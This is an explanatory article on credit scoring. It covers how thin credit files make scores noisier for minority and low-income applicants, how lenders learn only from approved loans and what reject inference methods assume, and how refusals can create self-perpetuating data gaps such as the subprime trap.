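To measure how much these differences matter, Blattner and Nelson sorted files into nine types. They called a file thin if it had fewer than nine accounts ever or less than ten years of history, and they divided the thicker files into those with and without a mortgage. They then split each of these three categories into files with no, mild or severe default history. For each type, they took the AUC across all applicants. They averaged the nine values twice, weighting them once by the minority group's mix of file types and once by everyone else's. Both averages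 use the same AUC values, so any difference between them comes from the mix.

The mix accounted for 0.025, or 46%, of the 0.054 gap in AUC between minority and non-minority applicants. It accounted for 53% of the gap by income. These shares are approximate because a population's AUC is not the average of the AUCs of its parts.

The nine types also show that some thin files have no late payments while others contain a severe default. About 43% of minority applicants had thin files, against 30% of other applicants. Thin files with no late payments were about equally common in the two groups, at 14% and 15% respectively. Nearly all of the difference came from thin files with a severe default, which 24% of minority applicants had, against 11% of the others. A lender can see from a thick file whether a default was a single bad year in a long record of paying on time, but a thin file gives it little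 to compare the default with. Both kinds of thin file were more common among low-income applicants than among those with higher incomes. In total, 69% of low-income applicants had thin files, against about a third of higher-income applicants.

The part of the gap that the mix does not explain lies mostly in files with no past default, where the score is used to predict a person's first default. Among thin files with no past default, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. Among thin files with a severe default, it was 0.688 and 0.665, respectively.

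One of the two explanations Blattner and Nelson offer is that some borrowers may already have missed payments to lenders that don't report to the main bureaus, such as payday lenders, which make small, short-term, expensive loans. To test this, they added records from FactorTrust, a bureau that covers payday borrowing. The gaps in AUC stayed at 0.047 by minority status and 0.077 by income. Payday loans are therefore an unlikely cause, though the test could not cover debts to family, landlords or informal lenders.

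The other explanation is that some people's first defaults are less predictable. Earlier research found that the earnings of minority and low-income workers are more exposed to recessions. If a borrower defaults because she loses her job a year after applying, even a complete file when she applied would not have contained the reason. Collecting more features would not remove this part of the gap.

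### Limits of the study

The group labels contain errors. Blattner and Nelson inferred race from names and neighbourhoods, then checked the results against mortgage records in which borrowers state their own race. Their method had put nearly four in ten of the borrowers who described themselves as Black or Hispanic in the non-minority group. Mixing up two groups usually makes them look more alike, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

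The income labels come from TransUnion's estimate, which uses card spending, balances and other features of the credit file. Someone could therefore land in the low-income group partly because their file is sparse, which would strengthen the link between low income and thin files. The estimate had a correlation of 0.44 with the incomes borrowers reported on mortgage applications.

The study also covers only one commercial score, VantageScore 3.0, and one market, American mortgages. The models that Blattner and Nelson built reproduced the gap, so it isn't specific to that score, but American mortgage applicants are not typical borrowers. The main sample includes only applicants with a credit score, which leaves out people with no credit file and those whose files were too short to score. The thinnest files in the study are therefore thicker than those of many of the people it excluded.

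### What a lender should make of a noisy score

A lender that knows a score is unreliable should give it less weight. To see how much less, let θ be an applicant's true creditworthiness, measured on the same scale as the score. Within the applicant's group, θ follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m. The score the lender sees is s = θ + u, where u is random noise that averages zero. Two more quantities describe how much the lender knows:

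- h₀ = 1 / (spread of θ in the group)², the precision of the group mean as a guide to any one member
- h = 1 / (typical size of the noise)², the precision of the score

"Spread" and "typical size" are both standard deviations. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each value of θ, given the score, is proportional to

e^(−h₀(θ − m)²/2) × e^(−h(s − θ)²/2)

The first factor is larger for values of θ near the group mean, and the second for values near the score. The most probable θ makes h₀(θ − m)² + h(s − θ)² as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives h₀(θ − m) = h(s − θ), and solving for θ gives

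best estimate = (h·s + h₀·m) / (h + h₀)

The estimate is an average of the score and the group mean, each weighted by its precision. Statisticians use the same weighting to estimate the default rates of small groups.

Suppose two applicants both have a score of 700 and belong to groups with a mean of 620 and a standard deviation of 60. The first has a thick file, and the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 30 points. The weight on the score is 60² / (60² + 30²) = 0.8, so the best estimate of the applicant's true score is 0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 620 = 684. The second has a thin file, and the noise is 2.2 times as large, or 66 points. The weight falls to 0.45 and the estimate to about 656. With a cutoff of 670, the lender approves the first applicant and refuses the second.

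The lender's arithmetic is correct. Given what it knows, the second applicant has only about a 38% chance of truly being above 670. But an applicant with a thin file needs a score of about 731 to get past that cutoff, while one with a thick file needs 683.

Noise can also help an applicant. If both had scored 560, the estimates would be 572 for the thick file and 593 for the thin one, and a lender with a cutoff of 580 would approve only the person with the thin file. Noise pulls everyone's estimate towards the group's average, so it lowers the estimates of the group's strongest members the most.

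With twenty million more loans, the lender would know the mean, the spread and the amount of noise more exactly. If its current figures are already right, the second applicant's estimate would stay at 656. Raising it would take more evidence about that person. When pieces of evidence are independent, their precisions add up, and reducing the noise from 66 points to 30 would take nearly five pieces as good as the original score. In practice it would take more, because one person's accounts are not independent: one lost job can lead to late payments on all of them.

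Few lenders work through this formula for each applicant, but a model trained on many thin files learns to do something similar. The features in those files predict repayment poorly, so the model keeps its predictions for those applicants close to the group's average.

### How much would equal precision change?

Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores is 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores, and the example uses that ratio. The other numbers in the example are invented and exaggerate the effect. On the published estimates, a lender using the score alone should move its estimate about 13% of the way from the score to the group mean for a minority applicant and 2% for a non-minority applicant. In the example, the figures are 55% and 20%.

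Measuring the noise was hard because lenders see information that researchers don't. Blattner and Nelson compared typical approved borrowers with those who only just got approved. If lenders' information were worthless, the two groups would default equally often. To identify the borrowers who only just got approved, they used the Community Reinvestment Act, a US law under which regulators examine how well banks serve poorer neighbourhoods. Banks lend more in those neighbourhoods shortly before an examination. If a bank makes 10 extra loans at that time and sees 3 extra defaults, the borrowers who only just got approved have a default rate of 30%.

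They then asked what would happen if minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's, with the applicants' actual risks unchanged. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, while the rate for non-minority applicants stayed at 54.5%, so the gap shrank from 17.1 points to 9.1. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer refusals of people whom a lender with perfect knowledge of their risk would approve.

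This halves the disparities only for minority applicants, although the paper's abstract describes it as doing so for disadvantaged groups in general. For low-income applicants, the approval gap fell only from 17.8 points to 17.0, probably because the estimated noise in their scores is just 1.2 times that of higher-income applicants. Their AUC is low largely because they resemble one another more in their true risk, which makes them harder to rank. So a low AUC for a group does not by itself prove that the group's data are poor. The low-income estimates are also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

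Even the gain in minority approvals depends on how lenders respond. In the calculation, more precise scores make the approved loans safer, and competing lenders then lower their cutoff until they break even. If the cutoff stayed fixed, the published estimates imply that minority approvals would rise by less than one percentage point. Most of the gain therefore depends on lenders using their savings to approve more people, and a lender with little competition might keep the money instead.

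In a separate calculation, Blattner and Nelson used only the credit score, leaving out information such as the applicant's debts relative to income and the loan's size relative to the home's value. The rate of mistaken refusals rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants, which shows that information from outside the credit file had been making up for some of its weaknesses.

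### Newer evidence from linked records

Judging by later citations, *How Costly is Noise?* has not been published in a journal. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as a 2024 working paper. The 2026 study links credit records to census responses and tax returns for more than 25 million Americans, so it can use self-reported race and parents' actual income.

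In the new data, about 91% of people had a credit file by age 30, with little difference by race or parental income. Black 30-year-olds had an average of 10 accounts and White 30-year-olds 11, but the average credit scores of the two groups differed by nearly 100 points. Bakker and colleagues trace most of that gap to missed payments in early adulthood. Thin files could still be the main problem for prediction, because their study explains why one group's average score is lower, whereas Blattner and Nelson measure how well the score ranks people within a group. The similar number of accounts also fits the finding that thin files without a default are equally common among minority and non-minority applicants.

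Young people's credit files predict poorly partly because of the kinds of payments people miss. The most common source of serious delinquency by age 30 was unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills, followed by medical bills. Traditional credit files usually omit phone bills paid on time but can list unpaid ones as debts in collection, so the file of someone who has paid 60 phone bills and missed one may show only the missed bill. Bakker and colleagues find that credit scores understate later differences in delinquency between groups, and that they do so most for people in their early to mid 20s, when files are shortest.

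In an earlier version of the study, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) looked at people with no late payments between 1997 and 2020. Their average score in 2012 was 13 points lower for Black people than for White people, and 12 points lower for people from the poorest fifth of families than for those from the richest fifth. Since the score uses only the credit file, these people's files must have differed in other ways, such as balances or account age. The researchers found broadly similar patterns when they replaced VantageScore with their own predictions, and they too attribute the patterns more to the information in the file than to the scoring formula.

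They are less hopeful than Blattner and Nelson about what better information would do. Because scores understate the differences in later delinquency, they expect more accurate scores to widen the gaps in average scores. Approvals could still rise. In the worked example, with a group mean of 620 and a cutoff of 670, reducing the noise from 66 points to 30 would raise approvals from about 11% of the group to about 18%, although the group's average estimate would stay at 620. With a cutoff of 580, below the group's average, the same improvement would lower approvals from 84% to 77%. Whether more precise scores raise a group's approvals depends on whether its average is above or below the cutoff.

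Scoring companies have extended scores to thinner files. Unlike FICO's score, VantageScore 4.0 does not require an account that has been open for six months, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* reports its claimed coverage as 94% of US adults. Scoring a file with one new account lets a lender's software process the application but adds no evidence to the file.

A blank credit file can mislead lenders about immigrants. US credit bureaus generally don't receive foreign credit records, so a newcomer who repaid loans for decades abroad starts with a blank file. *Immigration and Credit in America* (2025), a study of US credit records, finds that within a few years of getting a Social Security number, immigrants are about as likely as other people to have a credit score, and that their scores are then significantly higher than those of non-immigrants. A lender that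 judges a newcomer by the average for everyone with a blank file will probably underestimate that person's creditworthiness, and the newcomer will need several years of borrowing to show it.

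## Learning only from approved applicants

Unlike Blattner and Nelson, most lenders can't check how refused applicants repaid their other debts, so they build their next model from the loans they made.

### How an old rule shapes the next model

Suppose 3,000 people apply to a lender for loans, 1,000 in each of three risk bands with true default rates of 2%, 6% and 40%. Under its old rule, the lender refuses everyone in the riskiest band and approves everyone else. Two years later, it knows that 80 of the 2,000 approved loans defaulted, but it has no outcomes for the 1,000 applicants it refused. It trains and tests a new model on the 2,000 loans, then applies it to all new applicants, including people like those it refused. This is a simple case of the selective labels problem.

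The new model's training data includes nobody from the riskiest band, so its predictions for that band are guesses. A logistic regression extends the trend in its data to these applicants, which may or may not be right. Decision trees can't extrapolate, as *Fighting Sampling Bias* points out. They give an unfamiliar applicant the prediction for the nearest group in the training data. If that prediction is 6%, the model would predict 60 defaults among 1,000 applicants from a band where 400 would default.

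Testing only on approved borrowers is also misleading. The default rate is 4% among them and 16% among all applicants, so lending looks much safer than it would be if the lender approved more people. The test can also make the model look worse at ranking applicants than it is. A model that ranks the three bands correctly has an AUC of 0.81 over all 3,000 applicants, counting ties as half, but only 0.63 over the approved ones, because the old rule already rejected the people who were easiest to tell apart from the rest.

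Lenders call training and testing a model only on approved borrowers the "known good-bad" approach. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that it can mislead most about differences between groups. Suppose loan officers approve men with a certain file straight away but approve women with the same file only if an employer vouches for them. The approved women will then default less often than the approved men, and a test on approved loans will suggest that the model is too harsh on women, even if it is right about women applicants as a whole. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a judge who detains a defendant cannot see how that person would have behaved if released.

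Outcomes can be missing for most applications. Lending Club, an American online lender, published data on its refusals as well as its loans, and *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans with known outcomes and 337,277 refusals in the 2012 files, so 86% of these applications have no outcome. The files also record the loan amount differently. A refused application shows the amount the person requested, while a loan may show an amount reduced by the credit department, so a model that compares the two files may partly learn how Lending Club kept its records.

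### Why approved loans cannot settle the matter

Take 1,000 applicants whose recorded features are identical. The lender approves 600 of them, and 30 of those (5%) default. The default rate for everybody with these features is

P(y = 1 | X) = P(y = 1 | X, a = 1) · P(a = 1 | X) + P(y = 1 | X, a = 0) · P(a = 0 | X)

which here is 0.05 × 0.6 plus an unknown rate × 0.4. If the outcomes are missing at random, the unknown rate is also 5%, and so is the total. If the loan officers noticed something that the table doesn't record, the refused applicants might have defaulted at 20%, and the total would be 11%. The lender's files would be the same in both cases, with 600 loans, 30 defaults and 400 blanks. Without some assumption about the refused, the total could be anything from 3% to 43%, and a million more applicants handled in the same way would leave that range where it is.

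*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its fairness when outcomes are known only for some people, such as approved applicants. Calculating the trade-off exactly requires assuming that outcomes are missing at random, given the recorded data, and that every kind of applicant had a real chance of approval. If the decision-maker saw information that isn't in the data, the analyst can generally find only a range of possible values.

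When a credit model agrees with a lender's past refusals, that does not show the refusals were right. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, trained a scorecard on approved firms and then applied it to 264 that the lender had refused. The scorecard rated 256 as high risk, eight as medium and none as low, which the paper interprets as a sign that the refusals reflected genuine risk. But there is no record of whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The scorecard learned from firms that underwriters had already picked, so its agreement with the underwriters would look much the same if both were wrong about the refused firms.

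### What each method assumes

Reject inference methods estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, so that a lender can also train its model on their applications. *Reject inference methods in credit scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) sets out the assumptions that practitioners usually leave unstated. *Reject Inference*, an online account of this research drawn from a doctoral thesis, gives the derivations.

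Ignoring refused applicants also relies on assumptions. It works for logistic regression if outcomes are missing at random and the true relationship between features and repayment has the form the model assumes. With enough loans, the weights are then about the same as if the lender had seen every applicant's outcome.

The crudest alternative is to label every refused applicant as a defaulter. This assumes that the old rule never refused anyone who would have repaid. In the example with three bands, this method would mislabel 600 of the 1,000 refused applicants, and the new model would learn to repeat the old rule's decisions.

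Hard cut-off augmentation trains a model on the approved loans, uses it to score the refused applicants, and records a default for each one whose predicted risk is above a threshold. It assumes that outcomes are missing at random, because it applies a pattern learned from approved borrowers to refused ones. It also treats probabilities as certainties. If 100 refused applicants each have a predicted risk of 40% and the threshold is 30%, the method records 100 defaults, although the expected number is 40. *Reject Inference* shows that this relabelling pushes predictions towards 0 and 1, and that more data does not remove the distortion.

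A gentler version, fuzzy augmentation, gives each refused applicant a fractional outcome equal to the predicted risk, such as 0.4 of a default. This has no effect on a logistic regression. During training, each row changes the weights in proportion to (p − y) · x, where p is the predicted risk, y the label and x the features. If the label is the model's own prediction, p − y is zero, so the lender gets the same scorecard no matter how many refused applications it adds.

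Parcelling does allow for outcomes that are missing not at random. The lender sorts applicants into bands by predicted risk and assumes that within each band, refused applicants are more likely to default than approved ones by some factor. If approved borrowers in a band default at 10% and the lender picks a factor of 1.5, it marks 15 of every 100 refused applicants in that band, chosen at random, as defaulters. The more the lender trusts its officers' judgement, the higher the factor it picks. Parcelling corrects the data if this guess is right, but the approved loans can't show whether it is.

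Reweighting uses approved borrowers to stand in for refused applicants, who remain unlabelled. Each approved loan counts 1 / P(a = 1 | X) times, where P(a = 1 | X) is the probability of approval for an applicant with features X. If the lender approved half of the applicants with certain features, each of those loans counts twice. This method requires outcomes to be missing at random and every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval. The French lender that supplied the data in *Reject Inference* never lends to people without jobs, so no borrower can stand in for them.

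Very low approval rates cause nearly as much trouble. The German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable* accepted 63.4% of applications from existing customers but only 6.5% from new ones. The largest weight on an approved loan was 307, and after weighting, the 4,000 approved loans carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Dropping the 3,872 new customers reduced the largest weight to 50, but they are the people a lender most needs to know about.

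Heckman selection models, named after the economist James Heckman, try to estimate the hidden part of the decision. They use two equations:

- approve if Xγ + u > 0
- default if Xβ + e > 0

Here γ and β are weights, u stands for everything unrecorded that affected the decision, and e for everything unrecorded that affects repayment. If u and e are uncorrelated, outcomes are missing at random. If officers turned people down for good reasons that were not recorded, the correlation is negative. The model estimates the correlation along with the weights, but the lender observes repayment only for people whose u was high enough for approval. To account for everyone else, the method assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution. Ideally, the data also include a feature that influenced approval but does not affect repayment.

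A related approach relies on the opposite kind of feature, called a shadow variable, which predicts repayment but played no direct part in the decision. An earlier analysis of the German bank's data used the number of months an applicant had lived at the same address. *The price of a weak shadow variable* finds that this feature barely predicts repayment, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10. The earlier analysis estimated that the odds of approval were 939 times higher for a good borrower than for a bad one, but the data are compatible with anything from 1.6 to about 630,000 times.

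The paper also proves that choosing a better feature would not have helped. A scorecard built to predict repayment uses whatever features predict it, so any feature good enough to serve as a shadow variable will already have influenced the decision. None of the bank's 13 characteristics qualified, nor did any of the six in 1.8 million Lending Club applications from 2014. The proof assumes that the scorecard makes the decisions and was built for the same purpose as the analyst's model, so a feature that the lender could not use, or chose not to, might still qualify.

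Self-learning makes fuller use of the refused applications. A model trained on approved loans scores the refused applicants, labels those it is most confident about, adds them to the training data and trains again, until few confident cases remain. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) explain that this method assumes labelled and unlabelled people come from the same population, even though the lender sorted them to separate two different groups. An early mistake becomes training data for the next round, and the next model repeats it with more confidence.

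*RMT-Net* trains a neural network to predict refusals and defaults together. For applicants who look likely to be turned down, the network uses more of what it learns from the refusal task. Across ten datasets, it did 11.9% better on average than the best rival reject-inference method on a standard measure of how well scores separate defaulters from repayers. At any sensible lender, refused people default more often than approved ones, so predicting one outcome should help to predict the other. But if outcomes are missing at random, a refusal adds no information about default beyond the recorded features, and if the old rule was unfair to some group, training can push the network to learn the unfairness.

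*Reject Inference* compares the methods on three datasets of 180,000, 35,000 and 28,000 loans from the consumer-finance arm of the French bank Crédit Agricole. All the methods performed about equally well, and all got much worse once the simulated approval rate fell below 50%. The paper recommends training on approved loans alone unless the lender has real information about refused applicants or about how it made its decisions. The test setup favored that conclusion, though. The "refused" applicants were real borrowers whom the researchers removed by raising the old scorecard's cutoff, so no unrecorded information affected who was missing, and the models were logistic regressions with five to eight features.

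### The Monedo experiment

Researchers can only test whether a method works on people a lender would refuse if somebody lends to them. Few studies have had such data. Banasik and Crook's *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* uses data from a lender that had accepted virtually every applicant. *Fighting Sampling Bias* uses records from Monedo, a financial technology company that made very small loans in Spain. The records cover 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 refused ones, and 1,967 that Monedo approved at random, each with 2,409 features. Among the accepted loans, 39% defaulted, compared with 66% in the random sample.

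Monedo historically approved 20% to 40% of applications. If the 66% default rate holds for all applicants, these figures imply that roughly 73% to 84% of those refused would have defaulted. Treating them all as defaulters would therefore be wrong for about a fifth of them.

The researchers trained a scorecard with each method and tested it on the random sample. The table shows each scorecard's AUC, its Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome, so lower is better), and the share of bad loans a lender would get if it approved the 20% to 40% of applicants with the best scores.

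| Method | AUC | Brier score | Bad loans among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore refusals | 0.798 | 0.182 | 23.9% |
| Treat all refusals as bad | 0.668 | 0.235 | 31.4% |
| Label refusals by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 0.186 | 25.1% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.803 | 0.183 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 0.180 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 0.184 | 23.5% |
| Heckman model, one-step (bivariate probit) | 0.744 | 0.212 | 30.2% |
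| Heckman model, two-step | 0.803 | 0.183 | 23.8% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 0.176 | 22.1% |

Most of the established methods did about as well as ignoring the refusals, and some did worse. The researchers suspect that the Heckman models did poorly because Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which left little unrecorded judgement to detect. In their simulations, Heckman models beat bias-aware self-learning only when people overrode more than about a fifth of the scorecard's decisions.

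Kozodoi and colleagues designed their own method, bias-aware self-learning, with the weakness they had described in mind. It first discards the refused applicants who least resemble approved borrowers, because the model has too little data on people like them, and those who resemble them most, because they add no new information. A plain logistic regression then labels only the clearest remaining cases, assigning more defaults than repayments, and a stronger tree-based model is trained on the enlarged data. The procedure stops when the results no longer improve.

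The method cut bad loans by 18 in every 1,000 approvals, and most of that gain came from the filtering step. This is a problem for people outside the financial system, because the method first discards those who look least like a lender's existing customers. In simulations, it recovered only about a quarter of what the lender lost by not seeing refused applicants' outcomes.

### Testing with guessed outcomes

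The study's larger result came from comparing several estimates of each scorecard's performance with its actual performance on the random sample. Testing on accepted loans gave a typical error (root mean square) of 0.123 in the AUC, and reweighting those loans did no better, at 0.128. The researchers' Bayesian method had an error of 0.011. It also reduced the error in the estimated share of bad loans among those approved from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

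The method works as follows:

1. Put accepted loans, with their known outcomes, and refused applications, without any, into one test set.
2. Give each refused applicant a prior, meaning a probability of default assumed in advance. The researchers take it from the score the lender used at the time, or from an existing model.
3. Draw a random outcome for each refused applicant. Someone with a prior of 0.7 becomes a defaulter in about 70% of the draws.
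4. Calculate the AUC, or any other measure, on the whole test set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the average of the results settles.

The name "Bayesian" fits this method only loosely, because a standard Bayesian analysis revises the prior with new data, and here no outcomes for refused applicants ever arrive. The answer therefore depends heavily on the prior. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical applicants, 30 of the 600 approved defaulted. If the prior for the 400 refused is 5%, copied from the approved, the method adds about 20 defaults and gives an overall rate of 5%. If the prior is 20%, it adds 80 and gives 11%. A prior from a model trained on approved loans brings back the assumption that outcomes are missing at random.

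The researchers tested this weakness by deliberately corrupting the prior in simulations, and the method still beat testing on accepted loans alone. It also did so when hidden factors influenced approvals, though its accuracy fell. The errors can still be large. In one simulation, the true share of bad loans was 21%, but tests on accepted loans put it at about 1%. The Bayesian method reduced the typical error from 20 percentage points to nine. An old score seems to have been a good prior at Monedo, where software made the decisions, but there is less reason to expect that at a lender whose staff often overrule the score.

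The simulations also showed that the test set needs the same proportion of accepted and refused applicants as the lender's real intake. Monedo's main files and its random sample can't both match that intake. Accepted applications make up 69% of the main files, and even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the overall bad rate would be only 58%, compared with 66% in the random sample. Either the files include only some of the refusals, or the random sample came from a riskier set of applicants.

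### Is better testing worth more than better training?

The researchers conclude that reject inference has modest potential and that better evaluation is the more promising investment. They estimate the extra profit per loan at $2.97 from bias-aware self-learning and $29.27 from Bayesian evaluation, assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount owed on each default. The second figure looks too high, because it equals 7.8 cents per dollar lent, while the paper's own maximum gain from better evaluation is 5.67 cents. The loan sizes and interest rates come from American market statistics. The calculation also assumes that the lender is choosing a new approval rate and would otherwise choose it badly, so a lender with a fixed approval rate would gain much less.

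The AUC figures are stronger evidence than the dollar figures. The best method raised the AUC by 0.018, while tests on accepted loans gave an AUC that was off by 0.123, nearly seven times as much. An error like this can lead a lender to pick the wrong model if it varies from one model to another. Kozodoi and colleagues checked for this in their earlier study by training many versions of one model with different settings and ranking them on accepted borrowers and again on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so choosing among those versions by their results on accepted loans would have been little better than choosing at random.

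This also weakens much of the evidence on both sides of the argument about reject inference. *Reject Inference: Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness in Credit Scoring?* (2025) reports that some researchers attribute any gains to chance, while others see a moderate benefit. *Driving Financial Inclusion Through Advanced Scoring with Alternative Data* (2025) calls parcelling crucial to a model that uses bank transactions to score people with poor credit. Like bias-aware self-learning, the method in *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* (2026) labels only the refused applicants who resemble approved ones. The paper reports an AUC competitive with rival methods and better results on a version of kickout, a measure that Kozodoi and colleagues devised to judge reject inference without knowing refused applicants' outcomes. Kickout checks which known borrowers lose their place when refused applicants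 compete for the same number of loans, and gives a method a better score when those displaced are known defaulters. It is a sensible substitute, but it can't show whether the people who took those places would have repaid.

The sceptics' case has grown stronger in 2026. *The price of a weak shadow variable* tests how well a scorecard's weights hold up under a limited amount of hidden selection. It assumes that, among existing customers with the same recorded features, a good borrower was at most 1.65 times as likely to be approved as a bad one. Of nine weights that looked statistically significant on the approved loans, only one, for the worst class of credit bureau score, reliably kept its sign. According to the same paper, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that when a lender keeps retraining on its own decisions, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall, the share of relevant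 cases that a model finds, collapses. They propose approving a few refused applicants and observing the outcomes.

The researchers' ranking seems right for a lender, based on the evidence from Monedo, but it matters less to the people the lender refuses. Testing a scorecard only on accepted loans makes lending look safer than it is, so a lender that corrects the error may well approve fewer people. A better test also leaves the order of the applicants unchanged, so someone the scorecard wrongly places near the bottom stays there.

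Reject inference might move such a person up, which is why Women's World Banking (2024), a non-profit that works on women's access to finance, proposes it as a way to correct gender bias in refusals. But *Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness* says the methods may amplify unfairness if a protected group makes up too many of the refusals. Either result is possible, depending on where the guessed outcomes come from. If officers have been refusing creditworthy women, treating refusals as bad, or parcelling with a factor above 1, records those women as likely defaulters. Labels from a model of approved borrowers could help them, provided that approved women with similar files repaid well and there are enough of them to learn from. Real repayment records from another lender would be better still.

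### People who never applied

All of these methods need an application, so they don't work for people who never asked the lender for credit. Monedo's random sample also leaves those people out because Monedo drew it from applicants. The 66% default rate is for people who sought a very small loan from one company in Spain.

Suppose 1,000 members of an excluded group of 50,000 apply to a lender, which approves 200. Even if reject inference perfectly estimated how the other 800 would have repaid, the lender would still know nothing about the 49,000 who didn't apply. Those who applied may be unusually confident of repaying, or unusually short of money, and the lender can't tell which from the applications. If the lender then advertises in the group's neighbourhoods or opens a branch there, the next 1,000 applicants may be quite different, and a model that was right about all the earlier applicants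 could be wrong about the new ones.

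## How refusals keep data missing, and lending in order to learn

Reject inference deals with refusals a lender has already made, but the lender keeps refusing people. If it has misjudged a group, it may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

### Why only some mistakes last

Suppose a lender estimates each group's default rate by dividing the group's past defaults by its past loans, and refuses every group whose estimate is above 10%. It has made 100 loans to street traders, of which 12 defaulted, and 100 to taxi drivers, of which 5 defaulted. Both records are misleading, because the true default rates are 8% for traders and 14% for drivers. In each round, 50 people from each group apply, and borrowers default at exactly their group's true rate.

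| Round | Loans to traders | Estimate for traders | Loans to drivers | Estimate for drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 12.0% | | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 12.0% | 50 (7 defaults) | 8.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 12.0% | 50 (7 defaults) | 9.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 12.0% | 50 (7 defaults) | 10.4% |
| 4 | 0 | 12.0% | 0 | 10.4% |

The lender stops lending to drivers after three rounds and 21 defaults. Its final estimate for them is still too low but on the correct side of the cutoff, so the error doesn't affect its decisions. The estimate for traders will still be 12% in round 400. A manager who reviews the lender's loans each year will find groups it trusted too much, but never one it trusted too little.

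The lender can shut out a group for good because of bad luck alone. If it made 100 loans to each of many groups with a true default rate of 8%, about 18% of those groups would have more than 10 defaults by chance, and the lender would stop lending to them.

The estimate for traders stays fixed only because the lender judges traders solely by other traders. In a model with shared features, loans to other people can change it too. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) simulated lenders that used logistic regression to learn from the loans they approved. A lender that always approved the applicants it rated highest failed to learn when it made one loan per round from a fixed pool. It did well when it made several loans per round and new applicants kept arriving, though lenders that deliberately tried uncertain applicants did better.

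*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes other ways that lending decisions can distort later data. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, so people who can't borrow can't raise their scores this way. People who expect a refusal may stop applying. A lender may also charge a higher interest rate to a borrower who looks risky, which makes default more likely. The lender then sees whether the borrower repays, but a default seems to confirm its original estimate of the risk, even though the higher rate helped to cause the default.

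### The subprime trap

Bouyamourn and Tolbert (2025), in *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, model this loop with two lenders, a mainstream bank that charges a low interest rate and a subprime bank that charges a higher one. The mainstream bank turns away a minority group because it believes the group's repayments vary more than they really do.

The model makes these assumptions:

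- Each group's returns follow a normal distribution, and both groups have the same positive average return.
- Both banks know how much the majority group's returns vary, but each has only a belief about the minority group's.
- A bank may lend only if the chance of losing more than a fixed amount stays below a limit, usually 1% or 5%. Banks call this a Value-at-Risk constraint, and it takes priority over profit.
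- The minority group's true variance is low enough for the mainstream bank to accept. The bank believes it is too high, while the subprime bank finds the group acceptable.
- Only the bank that makes a loan sees how it turns out.

If a bank lends to one group whose return has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and accepts at most a 5% chance of losing more than L, the constraint becomes

σ ≤ (μ + L) / 1.645

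Suppose the expected return on a $100 loan is $5 and the largest tolerable loss is $20. The bank can lend if it believes σ is at most $15.20. The true σ for the minority group is $12, but the bank believes it is $17, which implies a 7% chance of losing more than $20. It refuses the loan even though it expects to make money on it. If the subprime bank's higher rate doubles the expected return to $10, its limit on σ is $18.20, so it lends even if it also believes σ is $17.

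Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that this can go on for ever. If the mainstream bank doesn't lend to the group in one period, it sees no repayments, so its belief stays the same and it refuses again in the next period. The group borrows only at subprime rates, despite having the same average creditworthiness as the majority.

The paper also proves that a temporary subsidy ends the trap. In each period, a regulator pays the smallest amount that brings the bank within its constraint, which in the example is 1.645 × 17 − 25, or about $3 per loan. The bank lends, sees repayments and lowers its estimate of σ, so the next payment is smaller. With enough loans the estimate approaches the true $12, which is below the limit, and the payments stop after a finite time. The subprime bank must then drop its premium to compete. A partial guarantee, under which the regulator covers some of the loss, also works,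 because in both cases the regulator is paying for repayment data that the bank would not have bought for itself.

The cost of a finite subsidy depends on how firmly the bank holds its initial belief. In the paper's updating formula, that belief counts as much as one observed loan. A single new loan halves the estimated variance, whether or not it is repaid, which is enough to end the trap in the example. If the belief counted as much as 50 loans, the bank would need about 34 new loans to end it, and the subsidies would total roughly $44 on $3,400 of lending.

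Bouyamourn and Tolbert's account of the trap and the escape from it is theoretical. Their evidence is earlier research on American mortgages, which found that Black and Hispanic borrowers relied more on high-risk lenders even when they had fairly clean credit records. They set out to explain this pattern, but discrimination would also fit it, and they do not test whether banks really overestimate variance.

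Some of the model's assumptions make the trap look harder to escape than it probably is. A bank that makes thousands of separate loans can spread much of the risk that worries the bank in the model, though not the risk of misjudging a group's average. The mainstream bank could also learn from the subprime bank's loans if they appeared in credit bureau files, so the trap is most plausible where high-cost lenders don't report repayments.

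The subsidy theorem assumes that the group is safe enough for the bank, but a regulator can't know this in advance. If the group's returns varied too much, the subsidy payments would never end, so a regulator would need to cap them.

### The price of finding out

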